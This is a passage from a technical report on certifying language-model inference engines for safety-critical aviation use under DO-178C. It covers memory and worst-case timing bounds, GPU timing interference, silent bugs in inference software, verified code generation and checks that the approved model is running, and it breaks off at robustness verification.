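Like the methods in the previous section, Vosti guarantees identical output only within one configuration. It runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out most of the largest models. To cover several GPUs, the proof would have to include the order in which they combine their sums. For mixture-of-experts models, it would have to show that other requests never affect how a request's tokens are routed.

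The proof also does not guarantee progress, because its definition of determinism allows an engine that never produces an output. Proving that the engine meets a deadline would require a separate argument about the scheduler, the available memory and the time each step takes.

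## Worst-case memory use and running time

A DO-178C applicant at levels A to C also needs worst-case figures for memory use and running time, which a proof of determinism doesn't provide. The applicant can calculate worst-case memory use from a few settings with simple arithmetic. Worst-case running time is much harder to obtain because it depends on hardware details that chip makers often don't publish.

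### How much memory a model can need

The weights take up a fixed amount of memory, but the KV cache grows with every token. For each token, every layer stores one key vector and one value vector per KV head. (In many recent models, several query heads share one KV head, which makes the cache smaller.) The number of bytes per token is therefore

$$b = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

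Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8 KV heads, with 128 numbers in each vector. In BF16, $b = 2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072$ bytes per token, or 128 KiB. A full context of 131,072 tokens takes 16 GiB, slightly more than the 15 GiB for the weights. Kwon and colleagues calculate that OPT-13B, an older model whose heads don't share keys and values, needs 800 KB per token.

Suppose an engine handles at most $R$ requests at once, and each may reach $L$ tokens, counting both prompt and output. The most GPU memory it can need is

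$$M = W + R \cdot L \cdot b + A$$

where $W$ is the size of the weights and $A$ is the size of the working buffers, which hold intermediate results. $A$ depends on how many tokens the engine may process in one step. The widest vectors in Llama 3.1 8B's feed-forward network have 14,336 numbers, so a step of 8,192 tokens needs 224 MiB to store one such vector for each token. NVIDIA's *Paged Attention, IFB, and Request Scheduling*, part of the documentation for its TensorRT-LLM engine, explains that a lower limit on tokens per step shrinks these buffers and leaves more memory for the cache.

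An H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, or about 131 GiB. With 15 GiB for the weights and an assumed 4 GiB for buffers, about 112 GiB remains for the cache. The length cap then determines how many requests can run at once.

| Length cap | Cache per request | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 tokens | 16 GiB | 7 |
| 32,768 tokens | 4 GiB | 28 |
| 8,192 tokens | 1 GiB | 112 |
| 2,048 tokens | 256 MiB | 448 |

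If the engine divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens, a partly filled last block adds less than 2 MiB per request. Prefix reuse adds no memory as long as the engine keeps old entries only in blocks that no active request needs.

The formula leaves out the host computer's memory, which needs its own limits. For example, the queue of waiting requests can grow indefinitely unless the engine rejects requests beyond a certain number. For models that accept images, vLLM also caches processed images in host memory. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, this cache is 4 GiB by default, and some setups keep a separate copy for each server process.

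### Reserving memory or sharing it

Safety-critical programs usually reserve all their memory at start-up, because a request for more memory while the program is running may be refused or take an unpredictable time. For a language model, this would mean setting aside $R$ regions of $L \cdot b$ bytes each and never using them for anything else.

*Pushing up to the Limit of Memory Bandwidth and Capacity Utilization* (2025) describes a system with a fixed limit of this kind. It runs LLaMA2-7B without an operating system on a small board with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The weights, compressed to 4 bits each, take up 3,556 MB and a 1,024-token cache takes 264 MB, which together fill 93.3% of the board's memory.

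Commercial servers avoid fixed reservation because most requests finish well below the cap, and nobody knows in advance which ones will. In the tests by Kwon and colleagues, OPT-13B left 12 GB of a 40 GB GPU for the cache, enough for about 15,700 tokens. With 2,048 tokens reserved per request, seven requests fit. vLLM, which allocates pages on demand, processed 4.3 times as many requests at once as the system with full reservation on real chatbot conversations. Across several models, it sustained 2.7 to 8 times that system's request rate at similar latency.

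An aircraft system that serves one crew would lose little by reserving memory, since it has few requests to fit in memory at once. It could also avoid page lookups, which made vLLM's attention kernels 20% to 26% slower than those of an engine with contiguous storage.

Paging doesn't make total memory use unbounded. vLLM reserves one large pool at start-up and hands out pages from it. The risk is that it may admit more requests than the pool could hold if they all grew to full length. When the pages run out, some requests have to wait, and engines handle this in different ways:

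- vLLM evicts a whole request and recomputes its cache later. In the original design, the most recent arrival lost its pages first.
- An engine can copy the evicted entries elsewhere and reload them later. Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues (2026), in *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM*, describe storing them in host memory, on disk or on other machines. The worst case then also depends on the disk or network.
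- TensorRT-LLM by default never pauses a request that has started, according to NVIDIA's tuning guide. To guarantee this, the engine must keep enough pages free for every active request to reach its limit, so new requests wait instead.

A shortage of cache space can also leave workers stuck until somebody restarts them. NVIDIA's *Known Issues and Mitigations* describes this fault as occurring after sustained heavy load in setups where separate workers handle prefill and decode.

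Paging therefore turns a shortage of memory into a delay. If a request is evicted after 100,000 tokens, the engine has to process all of them again before it can produce the next one. Vosti's proof settles, for one engine, whether the request then continues with the same text. An applicant could rule out eviction in a paged engine by choosing $R$ and $L$ so that $R \cdot L$ tokens always fit in the pool. This gives up most of the extra capacity that paging provides, but the memory bound holds without any assumption about typical requests.

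### Models that need less cache

In a layer with sliding-window attention, the engine can discard keys and values once they fall outside the window. Suppose 24 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers had a window of 4,096 tokens and the other 8 still attended to the whole context. At full context, the 8 layers would need 4 GiB and the 24 would need 384 MiB, for a total of 4.4 GiB instead of 16. During prefill, the windowed layers would also need room for the chunk being processed. An engine that never frees the old entries would still need the full 16 GiB.

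State-space models such as Mamba have no KV cache. Each layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it with every token, so memory per request and time per decode step don't grow with the length of the text. But the state has to summarise all the text so far, so the model can lose details that attention could have retrieved. Many recent designs mix state-space and attention layers. Their cache grows more slowly, but it still needs a length cap.

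### How long an answer can take

Let $P$ be the prompt length and $N$ the largest permitted number of output tokens. Since prefill already produces the first token, an answer of $N$ tokens takes $N-1$ decode steps, and

$$T \le T_{\text{wait}} + T_{\text{prefill}}(P) + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} t(P+i)$$

where $T_{\text{wait}}$ is the longest time the request can spend waiting and $t(n)$ is the longest possible decode step with $n$ tokens in the cache. The formula assumes that the engine never evicts the request.

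On a shared server, $t$ also depends on the other requests. vLLM puts all waiting decode steps into the next batch and fills the remaining space with pieces of other users' prompts. A worst-case step therefore contains the largest permitted number of requests, all near their length caps, plus as much prefill as the token limit allows. vLLM recommends a lower limit, such as 2,048 tokens per step, for steadier output, but this delays the first token because prompts need more steps.

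A minimum for each term is easy to calculate. Each decode step must read all the weights, about 16 GB for Llama 3.1 8B in BF16. An H200 can read at most 4.8 TB per second, so a step takes at least 3.3 ms. With a full context, the step must also read 16 GiB of cache, which raises the minimum to 6.9 ms. Prefill is limited by computing speed instead, because it does about two operations per weight for every prompt token. A 2,000-token prompt therefore needs about 32 trillion operations, which take about 32 ms at the chip's peak speed. Processing this prompt and generating a 500-token answer would take at least 1.7 seconds.

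These figures are lower bounds on running time because they assume that the memory always delivers its full advertised speed and that nothing else takes any time. They can show that a deadline is impossible, but not that the system will meet it. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on decoding speed, also counts the time chips spend synchronising with each other, which matters for models too large for one chip.

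Speculative decoding can bring the average time per token below this floor. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. In the worst case, the large model rejects every draft, so each pass yields only one token and the drafting time adds to the total. An applicant therefore could not count the speed-up in a worst-case bound.

### Why the output needs a cap

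The time bound needs a length cap because the model may never generate its end token. Models sometimes repeat a phrase over and over, and each repetition can make the next more likely. Sampling gives the end token some chance on most steps, but no fixed number of steps guarantees that the engine will draw it. Starting from a short prompt, Llama 3.1 8B would take at least 11 minutes to fill its context on the H200 if it never stopped.

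The cap is harder to choose for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer. This chain greatly increases latency and also enlarges the cache (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Rounding alone can change the chain's length by thousands of tokens, so a cap that is generous for most questions may still cut off the reasoning before the model reaches an answer.

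An answer cut off by the cap on output length can be worse than no answer. If the full answer is "descend to 3,000 feet after passing the ridge" and the cap falls after "feet", the output is a clear but dangerous instruction. The code that calls the model should therefore check whether generation ended with the end token or at the cap, and treat a capped answer as incomplete.

Another precaution is to put the critical part of the reply first. In *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) use a language model to advise a learner driver. The model must begin its reply with one of three control words, for no action, a warning or an intervention, followed by a sentence for the driver. The system caps replies at 30 tokens, so a reply that runs too long loses the end of the sentence but keeps the control word.

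### Finding a worst-case execution time

With $P$ and $N$ fixed, the remaining task is to bound the prefill and decode times on real hardware. Engineers estimate a worst-case execution time (WCET) in two main ways.

Static analysis works from the machine code and a model of the processor, without running the program. It finds the largest number of times each loop can run and the longest time each block of instructions can take in any possible hardware state. It then uses these to calculate the total time along the slowest path. The result is a true upper bound if the processor model is right, though it may be far above the running times seen in practice.

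Measurement-based analysis runs the program on the real hardware under demanding conditions and adds a margin to the longest time observed. It needs no processor model, but it can miss slow cases that the tests didn't trigger. Hybrid methods measure short pieces of the program and combine their longest times along the slowest path. Some analysts also fit a statistical distribution to the slowest runs to estimate how often slower ones will occur. This requires care when one slow run makes the next more likely.

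DO-178C doesn't prescribe a method. According to a 2012 blog post by Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools, applicants have to consider the effects of compiler options, linker options and hardware features, and should justify their chosen method in the final summary of evidence. The preferred approach in a supporting document, DO-248C, is to restrict the hardware and software to make timing easier to predict.

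A dense transformer is in one respect an ideal subject for static analysis, because all inputs of the same length take the same path through the program. The difficulty lies in modelling the GPU:

- Caches. Data in a cache arrives much faster than data from main memory, and what is in the cache depends on earlier work. (These are the chip's own hardware caches, not the KV cache.)
- Scheduling. The GPU decides which core runs which group of threads, by rules that its maker doesn't fully publish. An analyst can't bound the effect of an unknown rule.
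- Shared memory. Other programs on the GPU, and on many small boards the main processor too, compete for the same memory. Their requests can delay the model's.
- Preemption. Most accelerators lack the circuits to interrupt a task for more urgent work, according to Zou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture*. A memory copy generally has to finish once it has started.
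- Clocks. The chip changes its speed to control heat and power use.

Researchers have developed scheduling methods that guarantee hard deadlines on GPUs, but these methods don't determine worst-case execution times (WCETs). The standard task model in the survey by Zou and colleagues takes the WCET of each piece of GPU work as an input. Scheduling analysis can then prove that several tasks will all finish in time. If the WCETs come from measurements, the proof holds only if no piece of work ever runs longer than its assumed WCET. Hardware partitioning, which NVIDIA offers on some GPUs, reduces interference between programs but doesn't bound a kernel's running time.

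### Deadlines based on measurements

The driving coach shows that later runs can exceed a measured maximum. Prahlad and colleagues ran three versions of Llama 3 on a workstation with one GPU. They timed each model 300 times with the coach's prompts and set its longest time as that model's deadline: 186 ms for the model with 1 billion parameters, 250 ms for 8 billion and 613 ms for 70 billion. When they ran the whole system in simulated driving scenarios, the models missed some of these deadlines.

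The paper gives three reasons. The program that coordinates the system competed with the model for the computer's time, the system called the model every 100 ms, and inference took longer when the driver's behaviour and the car's speed changed quickly. The 300 timing runs had not captured these conditions.

Even under unchanged conditions, the longest of 300 runs would be a poor bound. If the times are independent, the next run has a 1 in 301 chance of taking longer than all of them. With that bound as the deadline, a system making ten calls per second would miss it about once every 30 seconds. Prahlad and colleagues don't need every deadline to be met, because conventional code takes over after a miss, as a later section discusses. The fastest model, the 1-billion-parameter version, was also the least useful. Its advice was so poor that the simulated car failed to stop at a stop sign.

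Kang (2026), in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, measured several causes of delay separately on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin boards, small computers for robots and similar devices. The boards' memory has its own clock, which runs at 3,199 MHz in the 25-watt power setting and 2,133 MHz in the 15-watt setting. Kang tuned the processor speed for an image classifier at the faster memory clock, then ran the classifier at the slower one. With tight deadlines, 25% to 28% of runs finished late. After Kang retuned the processor speed at the slower memory clock, at most 0.9% finished late.

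Two further effects delayed tokens when the board ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. First, the growing KV cache made each token only 2.5% to 2.7% slower over 2,000 tokens, but this raised the share of late tokens from 0.83% to 9.9% towards the end of the answer, at a deadline that had looked safe in a short test. Second, another program analysed images on the same GPU ten times per second. This barely changed the typical time per token, but it delayed 31% of tokens to 42 or 43 ms, and 32% missed a deadline of 28 ms per token. Kang's improved method rejected that deadline and accepted one of 44 ms, which 0.11% of tokens missed.

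Kang states that this is not a hard guarantee. The method accepts a deadline if fewer than 2% of runs miss it, which would allow up to about 20 late tokens in a 1,000-token answer. Late runs also came in clusters, with up to 16 in a row, so interruptions can last longer than the average rate suggests.

In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) tested an image classifier on a similar board, with a time limit of 100 ms per image. On the main processor, other programs raised the average time from 14.5 to 104 ms, and 1% of runs took longer than 165 ms. The outputs didn't change, so a test of accuracy or repeatability would have found no fault, even though the system missed its time limit in at least a quarter of runs. On the GPU, the same model stayed below 11 ms under the same load.

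Swami concludes that running the model on the GPU isolates its timing from other work, and reports that even four other GPU programs had no effect. Kang found that a single one could delay many tokens. The results may differ because Swami's classifier needed the GPU for only about a tenth of the time, whereas a language model generating text uses it almost continuously and depends heavily on memory speed. Swami's result is therefore weak evidence that a language model's timing would be isolated. It is also based on averages and 99th percentiles, which don't limit how slow the slowest run could be.

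### Hardware with predictable timing

Some researchers instead design chips whose timing is simple enough to analyse. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker, 2024) describes a processor in which each core has a small memory that no other core can use. A separate management core moves all data between these memories and the main memory, following a timetable that the compiler fixes in advance.

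This design allows a network's WCET to be calculated from the WCETs of its parts. The compiler splits the network into small tasks, and an analysis tool finds a WCET for each task on its own core. The cores can't delay each other, so these WCETs remain valid when all the cores run at once. The compiler then uses them, together with worst-case times for moving data, to set the start time of every task. The WCET of the whole network is the time at which the last task ends.

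The same group built the hardware on an FPGA and reported their tests in *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025). Running times varied very little. The variation came from the main memory, whose access times aren't constant, so the timetable has to allow for the slowest access. So far, they have tested only matrix multiplication, and they programmed the steps by hand because the compiler isn't finished. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices took 4.33 seconds in the best configuration. Llama 3.1 8B needs about seven times as many operations per token, so at that rate each one would take about half a minute.

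The design requires that data movement not depend on the input. A dense transformer meets this condition within one forward pass, though it needs either a separate timetable for each context length or one with enough slack to cover them all. A mixture-of-experts model doesn't meet it, because the input determines which weights the chip fetches.

Groq's chips apply the same idea at much higher speed. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TauLang*, explain that these chips have no caches and no hardware schedulers. The compiler decides the exact clock cycle and place of every operation. Data moves through the chip at one unit per cycle and never waits. For an operation to receive its input, the times must satisfy

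$$t_1 + d_1 + 1 + h = t_2 + s_2$$

where the first operation starts at cycle $t_1$ and takes $d_1$ cycles to produce its result, $h$ is the distance the result travels, and the second operation starts at $t_2$ and reads its input $s_2$ cycles later. Suppose the first operation starts at cycle 10, takes 4 cycles and is 3 units away. Its result arrives at cycle 18. If the second operation reads its input 2 cycles after starting, it must start at exactly cycle 16.

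On such a chip, a program's running time is the length of its schedule, but a scheduling error can corrupt the output. If the second operation started at cycle 17, the chip would compute with whatever data was there and return a wrong result, without stalling or reporting an error. The compiler is therefore a critical part of the trusted base. The compiler that Yang, Wu and colleagues built checks some timing conditions before it searches for a schedule, but they have tested it only in simulation, on single operations and network layers.

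NVIDIA, which bought Groq's assets, now sells systems with 256 of these chips. In an August 2026 blog post, NVIDIA reports a median speed of 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens, and almost the same speed with 10,000. The post gives no worst-case figure. On a set of coding questions, the median was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the answers exceeded 5,520. A fixed schedule alone wouldn't produce this spread between questions. Speculative decoding probably explains it, since the number of accepted drafts depends on the text.

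Fitting a model into these chips is also difficult. Each one has 500 MB of memory, according to NVIDIA's product page, so Llama 3.1 8B in BF16, with one request of 8,192 tokens, would need at least 35 of them. In some of NVIDIA's configurations, ordinary GPUs handle prefill or attention, and a fixed schedule on the Groq chips can't bound the time those steps take.

Communication between many chips also adds delay. Ma and Patterson suggest that when a message is late, the system could continue with an earlier result or made-up data, provided the quality remains acceptable. This would put a firm limit on the delay, but the output would depend on which messages arrived in time, so the same input could produce different outputs.

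There appears to be no published worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis of a transformer language model on any hardware. The nearest results come from FPGAs. *Optimizing Transformer Neural Network for Real-Time Outlier Detection on FPGAs* (2026) reports a constant running time of 37 microseconds for a small transformer that detects unusual data. On a GPU, the same model took 626 microseconds on average over 10,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 323 microseconds. This model is far smaller than a language model and doesn't generate text one token at a time.

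The FPGA system for LLaMA2-7B is a more realistic candidate. It has a fixed memory limit, no operating system and circuits built for one model, so an analyst would mostly need to bound main-memory access times. However, the board can read only 19.2 GB per second, so each token takes at least 0.2 seconds. Even a 30-token reply like the driving coach's would take about six seconds.

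## Frameworks, compilers and the size of the software to be certified

Each limit and proof described so far applies to one exact program on one exact chip. For a language model, the applicant writes little of that program, and most of it is general-purpose software that other people maintain and often update. There are usually six software layers between the weight file and the chosen token, and an update to any of them can change the output.

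| Layer | Examples | How an update can change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Weights, tokeniser, chat template, sampling defaults | A new template puts different tokens around the user's prompt |
| Inference engine | vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp | A new default switches to another attention kernel |
| Framework | PyTorch | An operation calls a different library function |
| Graph compiler | torch.compile, Triton | The compiler fuses two operations and skips a rounding step |
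| Kernel library | cuBLAS, FlashAttention | The library splits a sum differently |
| Driver and firmware | NVIDIA's GPU driver | The driver translates the same kernel into different instructions |

Some engines need fewer layers. For example, llama.cpp is written in C and C++ and does without PyTorch and its compiler.

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages of torch.compile, which vLLM uses. First, torch.compile records the Python program's operations as a graph while the program runs. It then optimises the graph and generates new code from it, in Triton for GPUs or C++ for CPUs. Finally, the Triton compiler or a conventional compiler turns this code into machine instructions. All this happens while the program is running, so part of the executable doesn't exist until the model starts. An applicant under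 DO-178C would have to compile in advance and freeze the result.

### What size means for a certifier

PyTorch has well over a million lines of code, and vLLM and llama.cpp have hundreds of thousands each. Vosti's verified engine, which supports far fewer models and features, has about 14,000.

At levels A to C, tests based on the requirements must execute every statement in the airborne program. If they miss one, the developer must find out why. A test or requirement may be missing. The statement may be dead code, left in by mistake, which the developer must remove. Or it may be deactivated code, meant for another configuration, and the developer must show that it can't run by accident.

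*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that engines typically support dozens of model families on many kinds of device. An engine used to run one model on one chip would therefore contain a great deal of deactivated code. Python makes it harder to show that this code can't run, because a program can decide at run time which function to call.

Every update also needs a change record and an analysis of its effects, and the underlying software changes often. ONNX, a widely used file format for neural networks, has a list of the operations that a model file may contain. Its maintainers had issued 18 versions of that list by 2023. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 149 additions and 217 changes to existing operations. By March 2026, the list had reached version 25.

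### Bugs that raise no error

Liu and colleagues sampled closed bug reports from five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp, up to December 2024, and classified 929 bugs by hand. Crashes made up 65%. Another 13% produced unexpected output, such as garbled text or results that differed from the original model's, and 1% were faults that the engine did not detect. The most common causes were faulty functionality (41%), incompatible hardware or software (29%) and configuration problems (23%). Incompatible versions alone caused 98 bugs.

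*The Foundation Cracks* (2025) instead found that misuse of programming interfaces was the leading cause, accounting for 48% of bugs in vLLM and 32% in Transformers, a popular model library. Liu and colleagues attributed only 75 bugs to such misuse and 184 to wrongly implemented algorithms. The two teams probably defined their categories differently.

Bug reports understate silent errors, because somebody has to notice a wrong answer before reporting it. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang and studied the 70 that developers had closed. Lower benchmark scores were the most common symptom, at 44%. Of the causes, 31% were in the engine's own logic, about a quarter each in model definitions and kernels, and 19% in numerical precision.

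In one case, Gemma 3's accuracy on a benchmark fell by nearly 30% in vLLM without an error or warning. When asked to total a food order, the model answered $29 in a reference implementation and $100 in vLLM. Developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations before they traced the fault to sliding-window attention.

The Ekka tool runs the same prompts through the engine and a slower reference implementation, and compares the intermediate values of each component. To separate faults from rounding, it calculates

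$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y \rVert}$$

where $X_T$ is the engine's result in a 16-bit or smaller format, $X_R$ is the reference implementation's result in low precision, and $Y$ is the reference result in FP32. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A ratio near 1 means that the engine is no further off than rounding would explain. If the ratio jumps to 40 at one component and stays high, that component is probably faulty. Ekka identified the right cause on its first attempt in 80% of test cases. An applicant could use the same comparison to help show that an implementation is faithful to the trained model, though the reference may have bugs of its own.

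Compilers have silent errors too. Li and colleagues examined 296 issues that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them (19%), torch.compile had produced a model with wrong outputs, nearly as many as the issues in which it had crashed. Of 116 confirmed wrong-output bugs that the team then studied, 38% came from faulty optimisation of operations, 34% from memory handling and 20% from errors in recording the computation graph.

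*Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) studied 123 bugs in the front ends of deep learning compilers and used the patterns to find 23 new ones, of which developers have confirmed 15. The most common specific fault involved shared memory. For example, if $y$ refers to the first row of a matrix $x$, adding 1 to $y$ should also change $x$, but a compiler that fails to record that they share memory may keep using the old values. Five existing testing tools together caught only 34% of the bugs in a benchmark, and none of those in graph recording.

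None of these studies gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many correct runs there were for each bug. They do show that an engine can pass its start-up checks, answer every request and still compute the wrong function.

### How an update changes correct results

A framework or compiler update can change outputs even if both versions are correct. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. If the chip rounds it to 1.51 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If the chip uses a fused multiply-add, which does both operations in one instruction and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0029.

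This happened on an aircraft computer in tests by Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*. They required the deployed network to match the trained one bit for bit on every test input, and eight of nine configurations did. The ninth failed because the compiler used fused instructions. A stricter compiler setting that turns these off restored the match.

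A new library version may also use a different kernel for the same matrix product, as Cankaya's tests of major updates suggest. Changed defaults are easier to miss because the applicant's own settings file stays the same. For example, if a vLLM release stopped using TF32 by default in its attention kernels, the logits of a nominally FP32 run would change.

An applicant would therefore need to fix and record at least:

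- the weights, tokeniser, chat template and sampling settings, each with a hash
- the exact build of the engine, the framework and every library they load
- every engine setting, including those left at their defaults
- compiler versions and options, the compiled kernels, and any stored tuning results that determine which kernel runs
- the model and number of GPUs, with their driver and firmware
- the limits on batch size and the rule for cutting prompts into chunks

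### Generating plain C

Developers can shrink the software stack that must be certified by using the framework only for training. A code generator then reads the model file and writes a C program with fixed loops and statically allocated arrays, which developers can review and test like other embedded code.

The toolmaker emmtrix offers a generator of this kind, emx-onnx-cgen. According to emmtrix's *New Open-Source Release* (2026), the generated code needs no operating system or dynamic memory and is, in the vendor's own assessment, "suitable for certification and code reviews". emmtrix's *New Release* (2026) reports that version 1.0.0 supports every operation in version 25 of the ONNX list, but not yet every data type. Later in March, the generator passed about 98% of the official ONNX tests, according to emmtrix's *New Milestone* (2026).

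No one appears to have published a run of a language model through this generator, and no authority appears to have given approval. An exported language model usually contains a single forward pass, so developers would still have to write the tokeniser and the loop that feeds each token back. The generated code is also single-threaded, which would make a model with billions of weights very slow.

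ACETONE, a code generator developed for aircraft software, has a narrower scope but stronger timing evidence. It handles only convolutional and fully connected networks, so it can't express attention. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) reports worst-case times, calculated by a static analysis tool, for an image classifier based on GoogLeNet. The total was 29.0 billion clock cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four. The gain was small because the two slowest layers were not split between cores. The tool doesn't model the processor on the team's test board, so the bounds are for a different chip. The analysis accounts for interference between cores only by adding a margin.

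*Performance first, trust later?*, a DATE conference abstract, describes Eclipse Aidge, which integrates ACETONE's approach into a larger toolchain. The abstract calls Aidge "well suited" to DO-178C, but this is again a claim rather than an approval.

### Qualified tools and verified compilers

A code generator can introduce its own errors. DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools, lets an applicant skip some checks on a tool's output if the applicant has enough evidence that the tool is reliable. The evidence required depends on the assurance level and on what the tool does. A generator that writes airborne code needs much more evidence than a test tool that could only miss an error. If the generator is not qualified, the applicant must verify its output as if a programmer had written it.

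Valot and colleagues combined most of these pieces for their helicopter network. They modelled the network in SCADE, a design tool with a qualified code generator, so they did not need low-level tests of the generated code. In four of their configurations, they compiled this code with CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code prescribes. All four matched the trained network bit for bit.

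The team stored the weights in a separate file, which the aircraft computer checks against a checksum at power-on. DO-178C calls such a file a parameter data item. Treating a language model's weights this way would let the developer regenerate the program without repeating the training run. The developer could also retrain the model without changing the code, provided the code was proved robust for the permitted range of weights. Valot and colleagues required the norm of each trained weight matrix to stay below its value before training. They also replaced unbounded functions with ones that clip values to between 0 and 1.

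This network takes 14 flight parameters at 25 points in time and returns one number. The team assumed assurance level C and describes its work as a starting point for certification, so the network is not an approved product. The method would also be hard to apply to a language model running on a GPU, because CompCert generates code only for CPUs.

### A stricter model format

A tool can generate correct code only if each operation in the model file is defined exactly. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) says that ONNX's mathematical definitions meet this requirement only "more or less". For example, the definition of a matrix product doesn't specify the order in which terms are added.

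The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group is preparing a restricted profile of ONNX with precise definitions. Its members include Airbus, Thales and ONERA, according to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*. In *SONNX*, Jenn stresses that the profile should meet safety-critical requirements without diverging from the ONNX standard. For each operation, members write a description with examples, a formal mathematical definition and a lower-level implementation. They prove that the implementation matches the definition, then extract C code from the implementation. Critical Software suggests using the result as a trusted reference for testing faster code.

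The networks verified so far are very small. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a published set of these proofs, includes only one network, a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. Slides from a student project at HASLab report formal specifications for nine operations, but complete proofs of memory safety and functional correctness for only three of them, including matrix multiplication. They also report a complete set of proofs for the chain of operations in LeNet-5, an early network for recognising handwritten digits. The project left three things to future work: rounding, the numerical correctness of convolutions, and softmax, which every attention layer needs.

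Valot and colleagues object that fixing each operation's algorithm rules out hardware-specific optimisations and makes the code much slower. Valot also co-wrote the SONNX paper that they criticise. A slow verified version could still help check a fast one.

### Small engines and proof assistants

An engine written for a single model family can be small enough to read in full. In *Bare-Metal Tensor Virtualization*, Kilictas and Alpay (2026) describe one they wrote in C++ for models with the Llama 2 architecture and used to run a 110-million-parameter model on a laptop. They call it deterministic, but their evidence is that generation times varied little over 256 tokens. They also give its speed as 61 tokens per second in one place and 316 in another.

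Even small code can contain a dangerous shortcut. Some Llama models use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the output layer, which makes the file smaller. If a file is smaller than expected, this engine assumes that the model shares the matrix in this way. It could make the same assumption about a truncated file and might then run with the wrong output layer. Checking the file's hash before loading would prevent this.

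In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) define neural networks inside Lean, a programming language and proof checker, so that a theorem and a running program can refer to the same graph of operations. Their definition of attention includes the mask, and they prove that the tiled calculation in fast attention kernels matches this definition at the level of the mathematical specification. They also ran small GPT-style models in the system.

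The proof does not cover the GPU kernels. George and colleagues assume that the kernels match the formal definitions, which developers can test. Running everything on the formal model of FP32 arithmetic would avoid this assumption but is much slower. One stage in the design of a small neural controller took about 1,212 seconds this way, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

| Approach | Largest or most relevant example | Has it run a language model? |
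|---|---|---|
| emx-onnx-cgen | Official ONNX tests | No published run |
| ACETONE | Image classifier based on GoogLeNet | No, attention is unsupported |
| SCADE and CompCert | Helicopter weight estimator | No |
| SONNX proofs | Logistic regression; LeNet-5 in a student project | No |
| Kilictas and Alpay's engine | 110 million parameters | Yes, with tests but no proofs |
| TorchLean | Small GPT-style models | Yes, with GPU kernels outside the proof |
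| Vosti | 31 billion parameters | Yes, with a proof of determinism only |

No authority appears to have approved a language-model inference engine for a safety-critical function.

### Showing that the approved version is running

After approval, an operator has to show that the system in service is the approved one. A cryptographic hash reduces a file to a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does. An aircraft computer could hash its software and weights at power-on and compare the results with the approved values. At 2 GB per second, hashing the 16 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 8 seconds. A simple checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker can alter a file without changing its checksum.

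A hash of the files doesn't show which kernel the engine will use, or whether a memory fault later changes a weight. A start-up test can detect some of these changes by running a few fixed prompts and comparing the logits with recorded ones. Logits are a better check than text because a different kernel often leaves the text unchanged. The engine's output must be repeatable, or the test will raise false alarms.

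For a hosted model, an auditor could keep a copy of the approved model and rerun a random sample of requests. If the provider secretly used another model for 1% of requests, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The auditor could save time by processing the prompt and answer together in one prefill pass. This gives an exact match only if prefill and decode produce the same bits, which Vosti guarantees and many engines do not. Otherwise, the auditor would need the original batch sizes and chunk boundaries to replay the request.

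Cryptographic proofs of inference let an auditor check a model's output without rerunning the model. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash, and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights, but generating it is slow. The 2024 paper "zkLLM" reports proving times of up to 15 minutes for one inference pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Later systems are faster, but proving still takes far longer than inference. These systems also generally use integer arithmetic, so they prove the result of an integer version of the model, not of the BF16 program that a GPU normally runs. On an aircraft computer under the operator's control, hashes and a start-up test would take much less computation and would check the program actually in use.

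## Bounding a transformer's output over a set of inputs

A matching hash shows that the approved program is running, but the test results behind the approval still cover only the prompts that somebody tried. Robustness verifiers try to cover a whole region of inputs with one proof. For an input $x$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, they aim to show that

$$m(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

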